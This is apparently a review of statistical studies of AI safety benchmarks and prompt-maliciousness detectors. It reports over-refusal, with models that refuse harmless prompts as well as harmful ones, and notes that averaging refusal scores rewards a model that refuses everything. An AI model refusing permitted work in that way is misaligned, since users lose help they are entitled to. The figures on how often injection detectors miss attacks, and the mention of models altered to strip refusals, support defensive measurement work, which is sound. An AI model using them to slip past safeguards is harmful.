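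With few detectors, the estimate of each prompt's θ is imprecise, however many prompts there are. In the one-trait model, a detector adds at most a²/4 to the information about a prompt, and the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. With six detectors that each have a = 1.5, the standard error is at least 0.54, more than half a standard deviation of the trait. If three of the six are near-copies, there are effectively only four sources of evidence and the standard error is about 0.67, but a model that assumes all six are independent will still give 0.54.

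### A single scale for hate speech

The strongest case for putting a complicated judgement about text on one scale comes from research on hate speech. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues set out eight levels of speech in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), from calls for genocide through neutral comments to supportive speech and counterspeech. They then wrote questions about nine components, such as insult and dehumanisation, and added a tenth question asking directly whether the comment was hate speech.

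The resulting data set, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, has about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater judged 26 comments, including six from a common reference set. This overlap connected all the raters, so the researchers could use the model to compare the strictness of two people who had rated different comments outside the reference set.

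Kennedy and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model. A Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination, and "many-facet" means that it also allows for differences between raters:

log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that rater j gives comment n answer k to question i, rather than the answer one step less hateful. θ_n is the comment's hate speech score, δ_i is the question's difficulty, α_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. A severe rater here is one who needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful.

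For example, the dehumanisation question has a difficulty of 0.61. If a comment scores 1.5 and τ_k is 0, a rater with severity 0 has a 71% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, while a rater with severity 1 has a 47% chance. The model attributes this difference to the raters and leaves the comment's score unchanged.

The table gives each question's difficulty and two measures of fit, infit and outfit. Both compare how erratic the answers are with how erratic the model predicts they will be, and both have an expected value of 1. Outfit is more sensitive to highly unexpected answers.

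| Question | Difficulty | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Attack or defence | −1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Status | −0.51 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Violence | 2.22 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Genocide | 3.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

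Kennedy and colleagues accepted fit statistics between 0.7 and 1.3, and all ten questions fall within that range. The status question, which asks whether the comment presents a group as inferior or superior, fits least well, with an outfit of 1.19. The order of difficulty matched their expectations, and the reliability of the comment scores was 0.94 out of a possible 1. Raters' agreement on the direct hate speech question correlated at only 0.60 with the full score, so the scale also contains information that a yes-or-no label loses.

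To get this fit, the researchers merged answer options that raters used inconsistently and excluded 31.6% of raters for reasons such as erratic answers or finishing too quickly, leaving 7,619. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments after exclusions. In the reference set, the scores did not clearly separate hostility from dehumanisation, or violence from genocide.

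Good item fit also doesn't rule out a second trait, because the fit measures mainly detect answers that are more or less erratic than expected. Kennedy and colleagues avoided factor analysis because it treats ordered answers as if they were evenly spaced measurements. They succeeded in building the single scale they set out to build, but they didn't compare one trait with several to test whether one was enough.

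Kennedy and colleagues prefer equal discriminations because they make comparisons between comments independent of the particular questions and raters. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* rejects them because safety prompts differ greatly in how sharply they separate models. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes an extension that lets raters differ in discrimination and consistency as well as severity. For detectors, unequal discriminations seem the better starting point, because a poor fit under equal discriminations might only reflect differences in how sharply detectors discriminate, rather than a second trait.

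The components of hate speech also suit a single scale unusually well. All ten questions correlated positively with one another, from 0.31 to 0.93, and the more severe components usually imply the milder ones. For example, a comment that calls for killing a group is nearly always disrespectful to it too. Intent and technique don't imply each other in this way, because a harmful request needs no wrapper and a wrapper can contain a harmless request. Ten questions about how harmful a request's purpose is might well fit one scale, but questions about technique would probably need another.

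### Language models as raters

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the human scale, all nine were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

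The researchers also built a scale from the models' answers alone. It put comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92, but the two scales differed much more on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. When the models answered these three questions, moving up one option did not consistently indicate a more hateful comment, so the options did not work as a scale. The models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one on violence, which means that agreement between raters doesn't show they are using a scale properly.

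Even after correcting for each model's overall severity, ratings differed significantly from those predicted in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models applied the general "hate speech" label more readily than expected, and most were less ready than expected to identify dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Ratings also differed significantly by the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. For instance, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected.

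Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised the severity of four models, reducing the odds that they would choose a more hateful answer by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. If detectors behave like these raters, an operator can't make their scores comparable by adding a fixed correction to each detector's scores.

### Five factors from two posts

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, came to a different conclusion about hate speech. They collected 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers, and worked with ten experts to write 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." They asked 170 people to apply the statements to social media posts.

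Parallel analysis suggested four or five factors, and the final model had five: violence, fear of particular groups, groundless accusation, moral violation, and a mixture of insult, slander and social impact. The model fit well (CFI = 0.991, RMSEA = 0.042), but Sang and Stanton had removed all but 13 statements, which improved the fit. Three of the correlations between factors were above 0.75, so some of the five may not be distinct.

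The study used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral. Apart from the contrast between those posts, the answers vary because the annotators differ. The five factors therefore describe how annotators' judgements vary, and can't show how many traits would be needed to describe thousands of posts. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus instead covers many comments, with a correction for differences between raters. The two studies are compatible, since people can disagree in several ways about comments that mostly vary along one scale.

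### A study of prompts and detectors

No published study appears to have fitted a model with several traits to malicious and benign prompts scored by many detectors. In the closest study, *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors of AI-written text on 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by language models. They coded each verdict as correct or incorrect, so the traits in their model are abilities of the detectors.

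They chose five traits after comparing models with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15. They did not try a model with one trait, so the comparison doesn't show that one would have been too few. Their model also estimates ten parameters for each text, five weights and five difficulties, from only 14 verdicts. Several of the detectors use the same language model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, to score text, so some of the traits could reflect errors those detectors share.

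The comparison of prompt detectors by Waibl and colleagues lacks the scores most useful for separating intent from technique, because most of the specialised detectors were tested only on their own task. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluated injection detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 together, but it included only seven detectors, three of which had been trained on the same data.

A better study could start with 100 tasks, half on sensitive subjects and half on everyday ones. The researchers would write eight versions of each task, 800 prompts in all, covering every combination of harmful or benign request, wrapper or no wrapper, and neutral or alarming wording. They would use many different wrappers and apply each one to equal numbers of harmful and benign requests.

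They would then run about 20 detectors on every prompt, including guard models, prompt-attack classifiers, probes and language-model judges, from as many developers as possible. To help avoid near-copies, they would check how strongly the detectors' errors correlate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) lists several standard statistics for this. People who had not seen the detectors' scores would rate intent and technique separately.

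*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) provides a template for such a grid. Every judge scored every essay, with repeats, producing over 100,000 scores. The judges' severity varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and all five comparisons between versions of a judge showed a shift, of up to 133 points. A study of detectors would therefore have to use fixed versions and repeat the judges' verdicts. Repeating a verdict reduces random noise, but it doesn't add independent evidence, a point Takayama and Shimizu make about language models that answer test questions.

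The researchers should keep the raw scores where they can, since a threshold would discard information. Takayama and Shimizu's method can combine probabilities with yes-or-no responses in one model. It assumes that both have the same expected value for a given trait. This may not hold for detectors, because a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of a flag.

The researchers would compare one-trait, two-trait and bifactor models on held-out tasks. They would hold out whole tasks because the eight versions of a task resemble one another. For each new prompt, they would estimate the traits from some detectors' scores and predict the other detectors' scores.

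The crossed design also allows a simpler test that doesn't depend on rotation. For each detector, the researchers would divide the effect of harmful intent by the effect of adding a wrapper, with both measured on the log odds of a flag. Under the one-trait model, this ratio is the same for every detector. For the invented detectors A, B and C, it is 1, 7.5 and 0.13.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
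|---|---|
| The ratio is about the same for all detectors | One trait, or the same mixture of traits in every detector |
| The ratio varies widely, and two traits predict new scores better than one | Detectors respond to intent and technique separately |
| Alarming words affect the main trait more than intent or wrappers do | The detectors share a confound |
| Detectors from the same developer have a trait of their own | Similar training |

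The researchers should also try item response models with additional traits, in case there is one they did not plan for. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), detectors that read a model's internal state to find injections fell into two groups. PIShield, which was trained to recognise the presence of an injection, and J-Lens, which looks for concepts related to attacks, were better at detecting unsuccessful attacks than successful ones. On Google's Gemma model, J-Lens had an AUROC of 0.788 for unsuccessful attacks and 0.519 for successful ones. An item response model with one trait for technique would not capture this difference between recognising an attack and detecting that it has worked.

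Topic sensitivity would be the hardest property to vary independently. A benign question about explosives is easy to write, but a harmful request usually makes its subject sensitive, as the request to read a neighbour's email does. The everyday half of the tasks would have to rely on cases like the forwarded invoices, which a detector can't fully judge from the text alone. So the study would probably separate intent from technique more cleanly than intent from topic.

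## What statistical studies of safety benchmarks have found

Researchers have applied similar statistics to safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts for testing how safely chatbots respond. These studies measure chatbots' responses rather than the prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about maliciousness scores. Finding that chatbots differ on three factors, for example, would not show that prompts differ in three ways.

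Some of the results do apply to detectors of malicious prompts. Many of the benchmark prompts come from collections that developers also use to train and test detectors, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. If two benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing but give different results about which chatbots are safe, they may rest on different definitions of harm, and a detector trained on both would inherit the difference. The studies also show how a scoring method can produce what looks like a separate trait, which could happen just as easily in a study of detectors.

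### Three factors from eight benchmarks

The largest of these studies is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The researchers fitted a one-trait item response model to each of eight benchmarks and estimated every language model's ability on each. They then looked for factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. For this step, they used only the 134 of 192 models that had a valid score on every prompt.

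A single factor explains 47% of the variation in abilities and fits badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 (below 0.06 is good). Two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. The CFI passes the usual cutoff of 0.95 only with three factors, rising from 0.88 to 0.97. But the RMSEA never falls below 0.06, and one version of parallel analysis keeps three factors while the other keeps two.

| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
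|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | String matching |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and a model earns a point for each one it answers. Ability on this benchmark correlates negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

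These negative correlations suggest that models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harmful intent. If they differed mainly in recognising intent, the better models would do well on both kinds of prompt, and the correlations would be positive. Models may be reacting to something both kinds of prompt share, such as a sensitive topic or alarming words. But the same correlations would appear if every model judged intent equally well, with some errors, and each applied a different threshold for refusing.

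Estimating one ability per benchmark assumes that each benchmark measures one thing. In an appendix, the researchers drop this assumption and fit statistical models with one to four traits directly to the responses of 134 language models to 5,055 prompts. The table shows how well each version predicted the responses of language models left out of the fitting. Higher log-likelihoods are better, as are lower values of BIC, which penalises extra parameters.

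| Traits | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain from the extra trait | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | – | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 2,286 | 582,976 |

Neither measure supports a single trait. BIC is best with two traits, while predictions keep improving up to four, though by less each time. The researchers therefore treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion and consider the evidence for a third trait weaker. Their caution about the exact number of traits seems right, since the largest version of the model estimates about 25,000 parameters from only 134 sets of responses.

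These results are consistent with *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, in which a one-trait model reproduced the ranking of language models on each of six safety benchmarks with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The study compared trait estimates with scores calculated from the same responses, one benchmark at a time, so high correlations are unsurprising. This comparison doesn't test whether the benchmarks share a trait, a question the researchers consider ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

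### Contextual harm or string matching?

"Contextual harm" is an odd name for a factor that depends on AdvBench, whose blunt requests look harmful without any context. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the study that use string matching, which typically means searching a response for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both, so the factor may partly measure how models phrase their refusals.

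The other two factors also correspond to differences in scoring method. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language models as judges, and neither benchmark on the truthfulness factor does. Do-Not-Answer's placement is especially hard to explain by content. It consists of requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers list it as a test of refusing harmful requests, yet it falls on the truthfulness factor, whose correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01.

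Keyword rules can badly misclassify model responses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested language models inside scaffolds, software that makes a model work through a task in several steps or calls. A keyword rule counted 160 of 407 intermediate responses as safety leaks, while a language model judge counted 18. Scoring refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

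This doesn't prove that string matching produced the third factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* doesn't specify whether a point on Health-ORSC means that the model refused or answered. If it means an answer, a habit of using stock phrases would raise a model's AdvBench score and lower its Health-ORSC score. The 0.58 correlation between the two would then count against the string-matching explanation. The factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, so it probably also reflects some real refusal behaviour.

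Fitting models to individual prompts can't show whether string matching separates AdvBench from HarmBench, because all the prompts in a benchmark share a scoring method. Rescoring the stored AdvBench responses with a language model would be a better test. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor with HarmBench, string matching would be the likely cause of the original separation. The researchers describe their factor names as "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs".

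### Benchmarks that share a concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly separated the best model from the median one, and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the required answer format. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

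Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks of the same safety concept did, with rank correlations 0.29 higher on average. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection often had near-zero or negative correlations with other benchmarks in their own group.

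The safety detection group is the most relevant to maliciousness scores because its benchmarks require a model to classify text, as a detector would. It contains a content-safety data set, a safety-judgement task and a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. These three benchmarks give only three pairs to compare, which is a small sample, but their disagreement is consistent with the many meanings of "unsafe" in harm taxonomies.

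Weak correlations could mean that a concept has several parts, as the Apgar score does, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad.

The study also compared individual responses on 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, it hid 20% of the responses and predicted them in two ways, with one trait per model for both benchmarks and with a separate trait for each benchmark. The table shows how much using separate traits improved the AUROC.

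| Pairs of benchmarks | Mean improvement |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modelling two concepts as separate traits helped most for refusal and over-refusal, with an improvement of 0.062. This seems to contradict the finding that HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard lie at opposite ends of one factor. The likely reason is that the shared-trait model can't represent an inverse relationship, because more of the trait always raises the chance of scoring a point on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and reverse the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capabilities, but they report no such reversal for over-refusal. The improvement could therefore come from two traits or from a single trait with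 two ends.

The average rank correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks was −0.42. Perfect measures of opposite ends of one trait would correlate at −1, so something else must contribute, such as measurement error or a real difference in how well models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Reversing the over-refusal scores and refitting the statistical models would help separate these explanations.

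The size of the improvements is also hard to interpret because the statistical models assume that every prompt has the same discrimination, meaning that each prompt distinguishes between language models equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports tests that reject this assumption on all eight of its benchmarks. If one benchmark distinguishes between language models more sharply than another, modeling separate traits can improve predictions even when both benchmarks measure the same thing.

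### Score format and concept

Desai and colleagues found a clear method effect among bias benchmarks. Correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree more than one benchmark's gender and race scores do.

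They also used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a language model as judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. With two formats (language-model judge and everything else), it was 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared concept.

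Those figures probably overstate the effect of format. Nearly all the refusal benchmarks in this comparison use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so the effect of format is hard to separate from the effect of subject. The regression treats reasoning and comprehension as different concepts with the same format, but they may correlate simply because capable models do well on both. That correlation would inflate the estimated effect of format.

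Only a multiple-choice version of the refusal benchmark SG-Bench separates the effect of answer format from that of testing refusal. Its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the free-text refusal benchmarks. Its correlation of about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks does not show that it measures reasoning, because benchmarks can rank models similarly without sharing a trait. Using separate traits for the two benchmarks in each pair improved predictions by 0.035 and 0.030, well above the averages for comparisons of safety with capability.

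Scoring rules can also combine two properties in one score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

The best way to separate prompts from scoring is to cross them, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They used five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ran 13 open models on every prompt, saved one response per model to each prompt, and judged every response with all five scorers. A scorer includes the judge, its instructions and its threshold.

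The scorers' standards differed widely. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97.4% of responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe. On the same prompts, the rate was about 45% with the StrongREJECT scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details, whereas the ForbiddenQuestions scorer apparently counts almost any answer as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from comparisons that depended on differences between models because it barely distinguished between them.

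Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that swapping the scorer changed a model's measured unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099. They call the comparison suggestive. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05.

Scorers disagreed most about responses to the HarmEval prompts, with an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with 0.107 for StrongREJECT's prompts. HarmEval kept only prompts that an older toxicity classifier rated at 0.7 or above, which selected for toxic wording. StrongREJECT selected prompts with specific answers that someone could check. Selecting prompts by surface style may therefore make scorers disagree more about what counts as harm, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

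Scorers also weighed different properties on the prompts they disagreed about most. For example, when a user asked how "I could" get someone's personal details by phone, some scorers gave weight to the stated purpose and others to how specific the response was, so they disagreed over whether to judge intent or outcome.

### Which kinds of harm agree across benchmarks

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also built a version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with kinds of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. A kind of harm passes their test if its scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly than scores for different kinds of harm on the same benchmark. The table shows average rank correlations.

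| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
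| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Results for fraud agree well across benchmarks, but fraud barely qualifies as a separate trait, because 0.842 is hardly higher than 0.813. The pattern looks more like one general trait, such as a readiness to comply with any harmful request, and fraud is one way to measure it. Checking this would also require the correlations between different harms on different benchmarks, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report. If those were also around 0.8, a single trait would be the natural explanation.

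Privacy appears to be subject to a method effect, because a benchmark's privacy ranking resembles its own rankings for other harms more than it resembles another benchmark's privacy ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the privacy categories may cover different things in different benchmarks. A single maliciousness score might therefore work tolerably for fraud and malware but hide disagreements about privacy and political campaigning, though only a study of detectors could confirm that.

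### Would a model's average score hold up elsewhere?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed from reliability theory, asks how far a score would hold up under different conditions of measurement. Gringras applied it to average safety scores. The study tested six language models on four benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The generalizability coefficient is

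G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms/4 + σ²_mb/4 + σ²_msb/16)

The term σ²_m is the variance due to stable differences between models. The other terms measure how much the differences between models change with the scaffold, with the benchmark and with the combination of both, and the combination term also includes leftover error. These terms are divided by 4 or 16 because scores are averaged over four scaffolds, four benchmarks or all 16 combinations. G ranges from 0, when the average reflects no stable differences between models, to 1, when it reflects only those differences.

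The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. It comes from five models, because the sixth had no usable results on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear. The interval is so wide that the average could be anything from worthless to very reliable.

The estimate also changes with reasonable choices in the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and to 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Before Gringras excluded faulty records, it was 0.00. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalizability, which matches the 0.00 estimate but claims more than the interval supports.

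Benchmarks explained 15.1% of the variation in individual outcomes and scaffolds 0.5%. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty. These don't by themselves show that the benchmarks measure different traits, because models could score much higher on one benchmark than on another and still rank in the same order on both. The interaction between model and benchmark is more informative, because it shows whether differences between models change from one benchmark to another. It explained 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% for overall differences between models. Most of the rest was variation within each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark.

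The ranking of models also changed with question format. On the same 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models answered freely. The two formats also used different scorers, so the experiment can't show whether the reversal came from the models' behavior or from the scoring.

In a separate test of other agent software, Gringras found a clear case of a scoring error creating a false difference. The scoring code took a standalone capital letter as the model's answer, and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I" instead. Software that encouraged long answers therefore appeared to make models worse at recalling facts, by 48 percentage points in one comparison. Correcting the code reduced the gap to 15 points. A factor analysis of the original scores could easily have produced an apparent trait that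 was really an effect of wordiness.

### How judges affect AILuminate scores

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much judges contribute to uncertainty in AILuminate scores. MLCommons, which produces the benchmark, funded the work. Three language models used five wordings of the judging instruction to judge 141 responses from four chatbots to 36 prompts.

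| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges in average severity | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instruction | 12.4% |

Together, the three sources involving judges account for about 73% of the variance. This variance is the uncertainty in an average over many verdicts, so it includes almost none of the random variation between repeated verdicts, which is large for a single response. The three judges were not AILuminate's own evaluator, so the percentages don't describe the error in AILuminate's published grades.

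A judge that is equally strict with every response shifts the average score but doesn't create a second trait, and a many-facet Rasch model could correct for this severity. When judges disagree about particular responses, however, they may be applying different ideas of harm. The 16.7% for this disagreement is therefore more relevant to whether safety is one construct than the 43.8% for severity, though it could also include random error specific to particular judges and responses.

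For comparison, Messing analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. One wording, which Messing excluded, did not tell models to reply with a letter, so the software cut off many of their answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%, making sensitivity to wording look like the main thing the exam measured.

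### Apparent conflicts between the studies

Using different methods, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and Desai and colleagues both found that language models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tend to have lower scores for answering harmless ones. Averaging the two kinds of score therefore cancels out part of what they measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18 with the original scores and 0.78 after OR-Bench-Hard's scores were reversed. With that reversal, the average is a coherent measure of strictness, so a model that refused everything would get the top score.

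The studies seem to disagree about how much the judge affects results. Messing, like Khan and Hadfield-Menell, found large judge or scorer effects. But when Desai and colleagues replaced the judge on four benchmarks with a different language model, none of their main results moved by more than 0.06. The findings probably differ because Desai and colleagues compared rankings, which don't change when a judge is stricter with every model, and kept the same kind of scoring, whereas Khan and Hadfield-Menell also changed the instructions and thresholds.

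Studies can also use the same benchmark to represent different concepts. TruthfulQA defines a safety factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which scores free-text answers by their similarity to reference answers. Desai and colleagues use the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and classify it as a test of knowledge. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a correlation involving TruthfulQA in one study can't confirm or refute a correlation in the other.

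### How few models there are

All these studies have thousands of responses, but correlations between benchmarks depend on the number of models.

| Study | Models behind the main result | Main concern about the sample |
|---|---|---|
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | Many are close relatives |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | They belong to 31 families |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 | Several are extreme or specialised versions |
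| Gringras | 5 | Too few to estimate how much models differ |
| Messing | 4, with 3 judges | Only 36 prompts |

The 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen series, many of them versions of the same few systems. If related models phrase refusals similarly, they can strengthen a factor without adding much independent evidence. Desai and colleagues accounted for relatedness by resampling whole model families when they calculated confidence intervals for their correlations. The 192 models also include Llama Guard 4, which classifies text instead of answering it.

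With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.842 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, and one of 0.290 has an interval from about −0.31 to 0.73. Khan and Hadfield-Menell averaged correlations over several pairs of benchmarks, which narrows these intervals somewhat, but all the pairs use the same 13 models. The difference between 0.842 and 0.813 for fraud is therefore too small to be informative. The difference for privacy is much larger, though the estimate is still imprecise.

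Three of the 13 models are "abliterated", meaning modified to remove most refusals. Two of these ranked among the four least safe under every combination of prompts and scorers, while Google's Gemma was always among the three safest. Such extreme models raise correlations between almost any two safety benchmarks. The rankings agreed much less in the middle, where the position of one model fine-tuned for finance varied by nine places depending on the prompts and scorer.

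## When a single number misleads a deployment decision

An operator who can only answer a prompt or block it can, in principle, always base that decision on one number, without knowing how many constructs lie behind it. But the right number depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and what prompts people send her, so a detector's developer can't work it out in advance.

### One decision, one number

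Suppose there is only one kind of attack, and let p be the probability that a particular prompt is one. Missing an attack costs C_M, blocking a benign prompt costs C_B, and correct decisions cost nothing. The operator's expected loss is p × C_M if she allows the prompt and (1 − p) × C_B if she blocks it, so blocking is cheaper when

p > C_B / (C_B + C_M)

If a missed attack is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a deployer should block any prompt whose probability of being an attack is above 1/50.

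The value of p depends on the operator's traffic as well as on the prompt. Suppose a wording is 200 times as common in attacks as in benign prompts. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, a prompt with that wording has a p of 0.67. If only one in 10,000 is an attack, its p is 0.02. The prompts keep the same ranking, because wording that is more typical of attacks always gives a higher p, so the operator can keep her detector and adjust the threshold.

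With several kinds of attack, the order can change too. Let π_k be the share of traffic that consists of attacks of kind k, c_k the cost of missing one, and r_k how many times as common the prompt is among those attacks as among benign prompts. With π_0 as the benign share of traffic, blocking is cheaper when

Σ_k π_k c_k r_k > π_0 C_B

The left side is still a single number, so one threshold is enough. But it combines the different kinds of attack, weighting each by its frequency times the harm it does. Two operators with different weights may need to rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

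Suppose prompt A has a 30% chance of being a harmful request and a 2% chance of being an injection, while prompt B has a 2% chance of being a harmful request and a 20% chance of being an injection. A false alarm carries a penalty of 1. For a chatbot, the penalty is 10 for missing a harmful request and 1 for missing an injection. For an agent that can send emails, the last two penalties are reversed.

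| Product | Prompt | Expected loss if allowed | Expected loss if blocked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A | 3.02 | 0.68 | Block |
| Chatbot | B | 0.40 | 0.78 | Allow |
| Agent | A | 0.50 | 0.68 | Allow |
| Agent | B | 2.02 | 0.78 | Block |

The chatbot's operator needs A to score above B, and the agent's operator needs the opposite. No shared maliciousness score can work for both operators, even if each sets her own threshold.

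A developer who trains a detector on pooled data sets also chooses how much weight each kind of prompt gets, perhaps without meaning to. Ordinary training treats each kind's share of the pool as its share of traffic, and treats all misses as equally serious.

### Choosing between two detectors

A single average can also mislead an operator choosing a detector. In Fomin's tests on unseen data sets, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of harmful requests and 27.4% of indirect injections, an average of 62.4%. Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% and 37.3%, an average of 37.0%. Llama Guard looks much better on average, but it caught a smaller share of the indirect injections.

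The table applies these rates to 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are malicious. Llama Guard flagged 3.0% of benign prompts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4%, so they would raise 297 and 40 false alarms among the other 9,900.

| The 100 malicious prompts | Caught by Llama Guard | Caught by Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 97 | 37 |
| Half harmful requests, half indirect injections | 62 | 37 |
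| All indirect injections | 27 | 37 |

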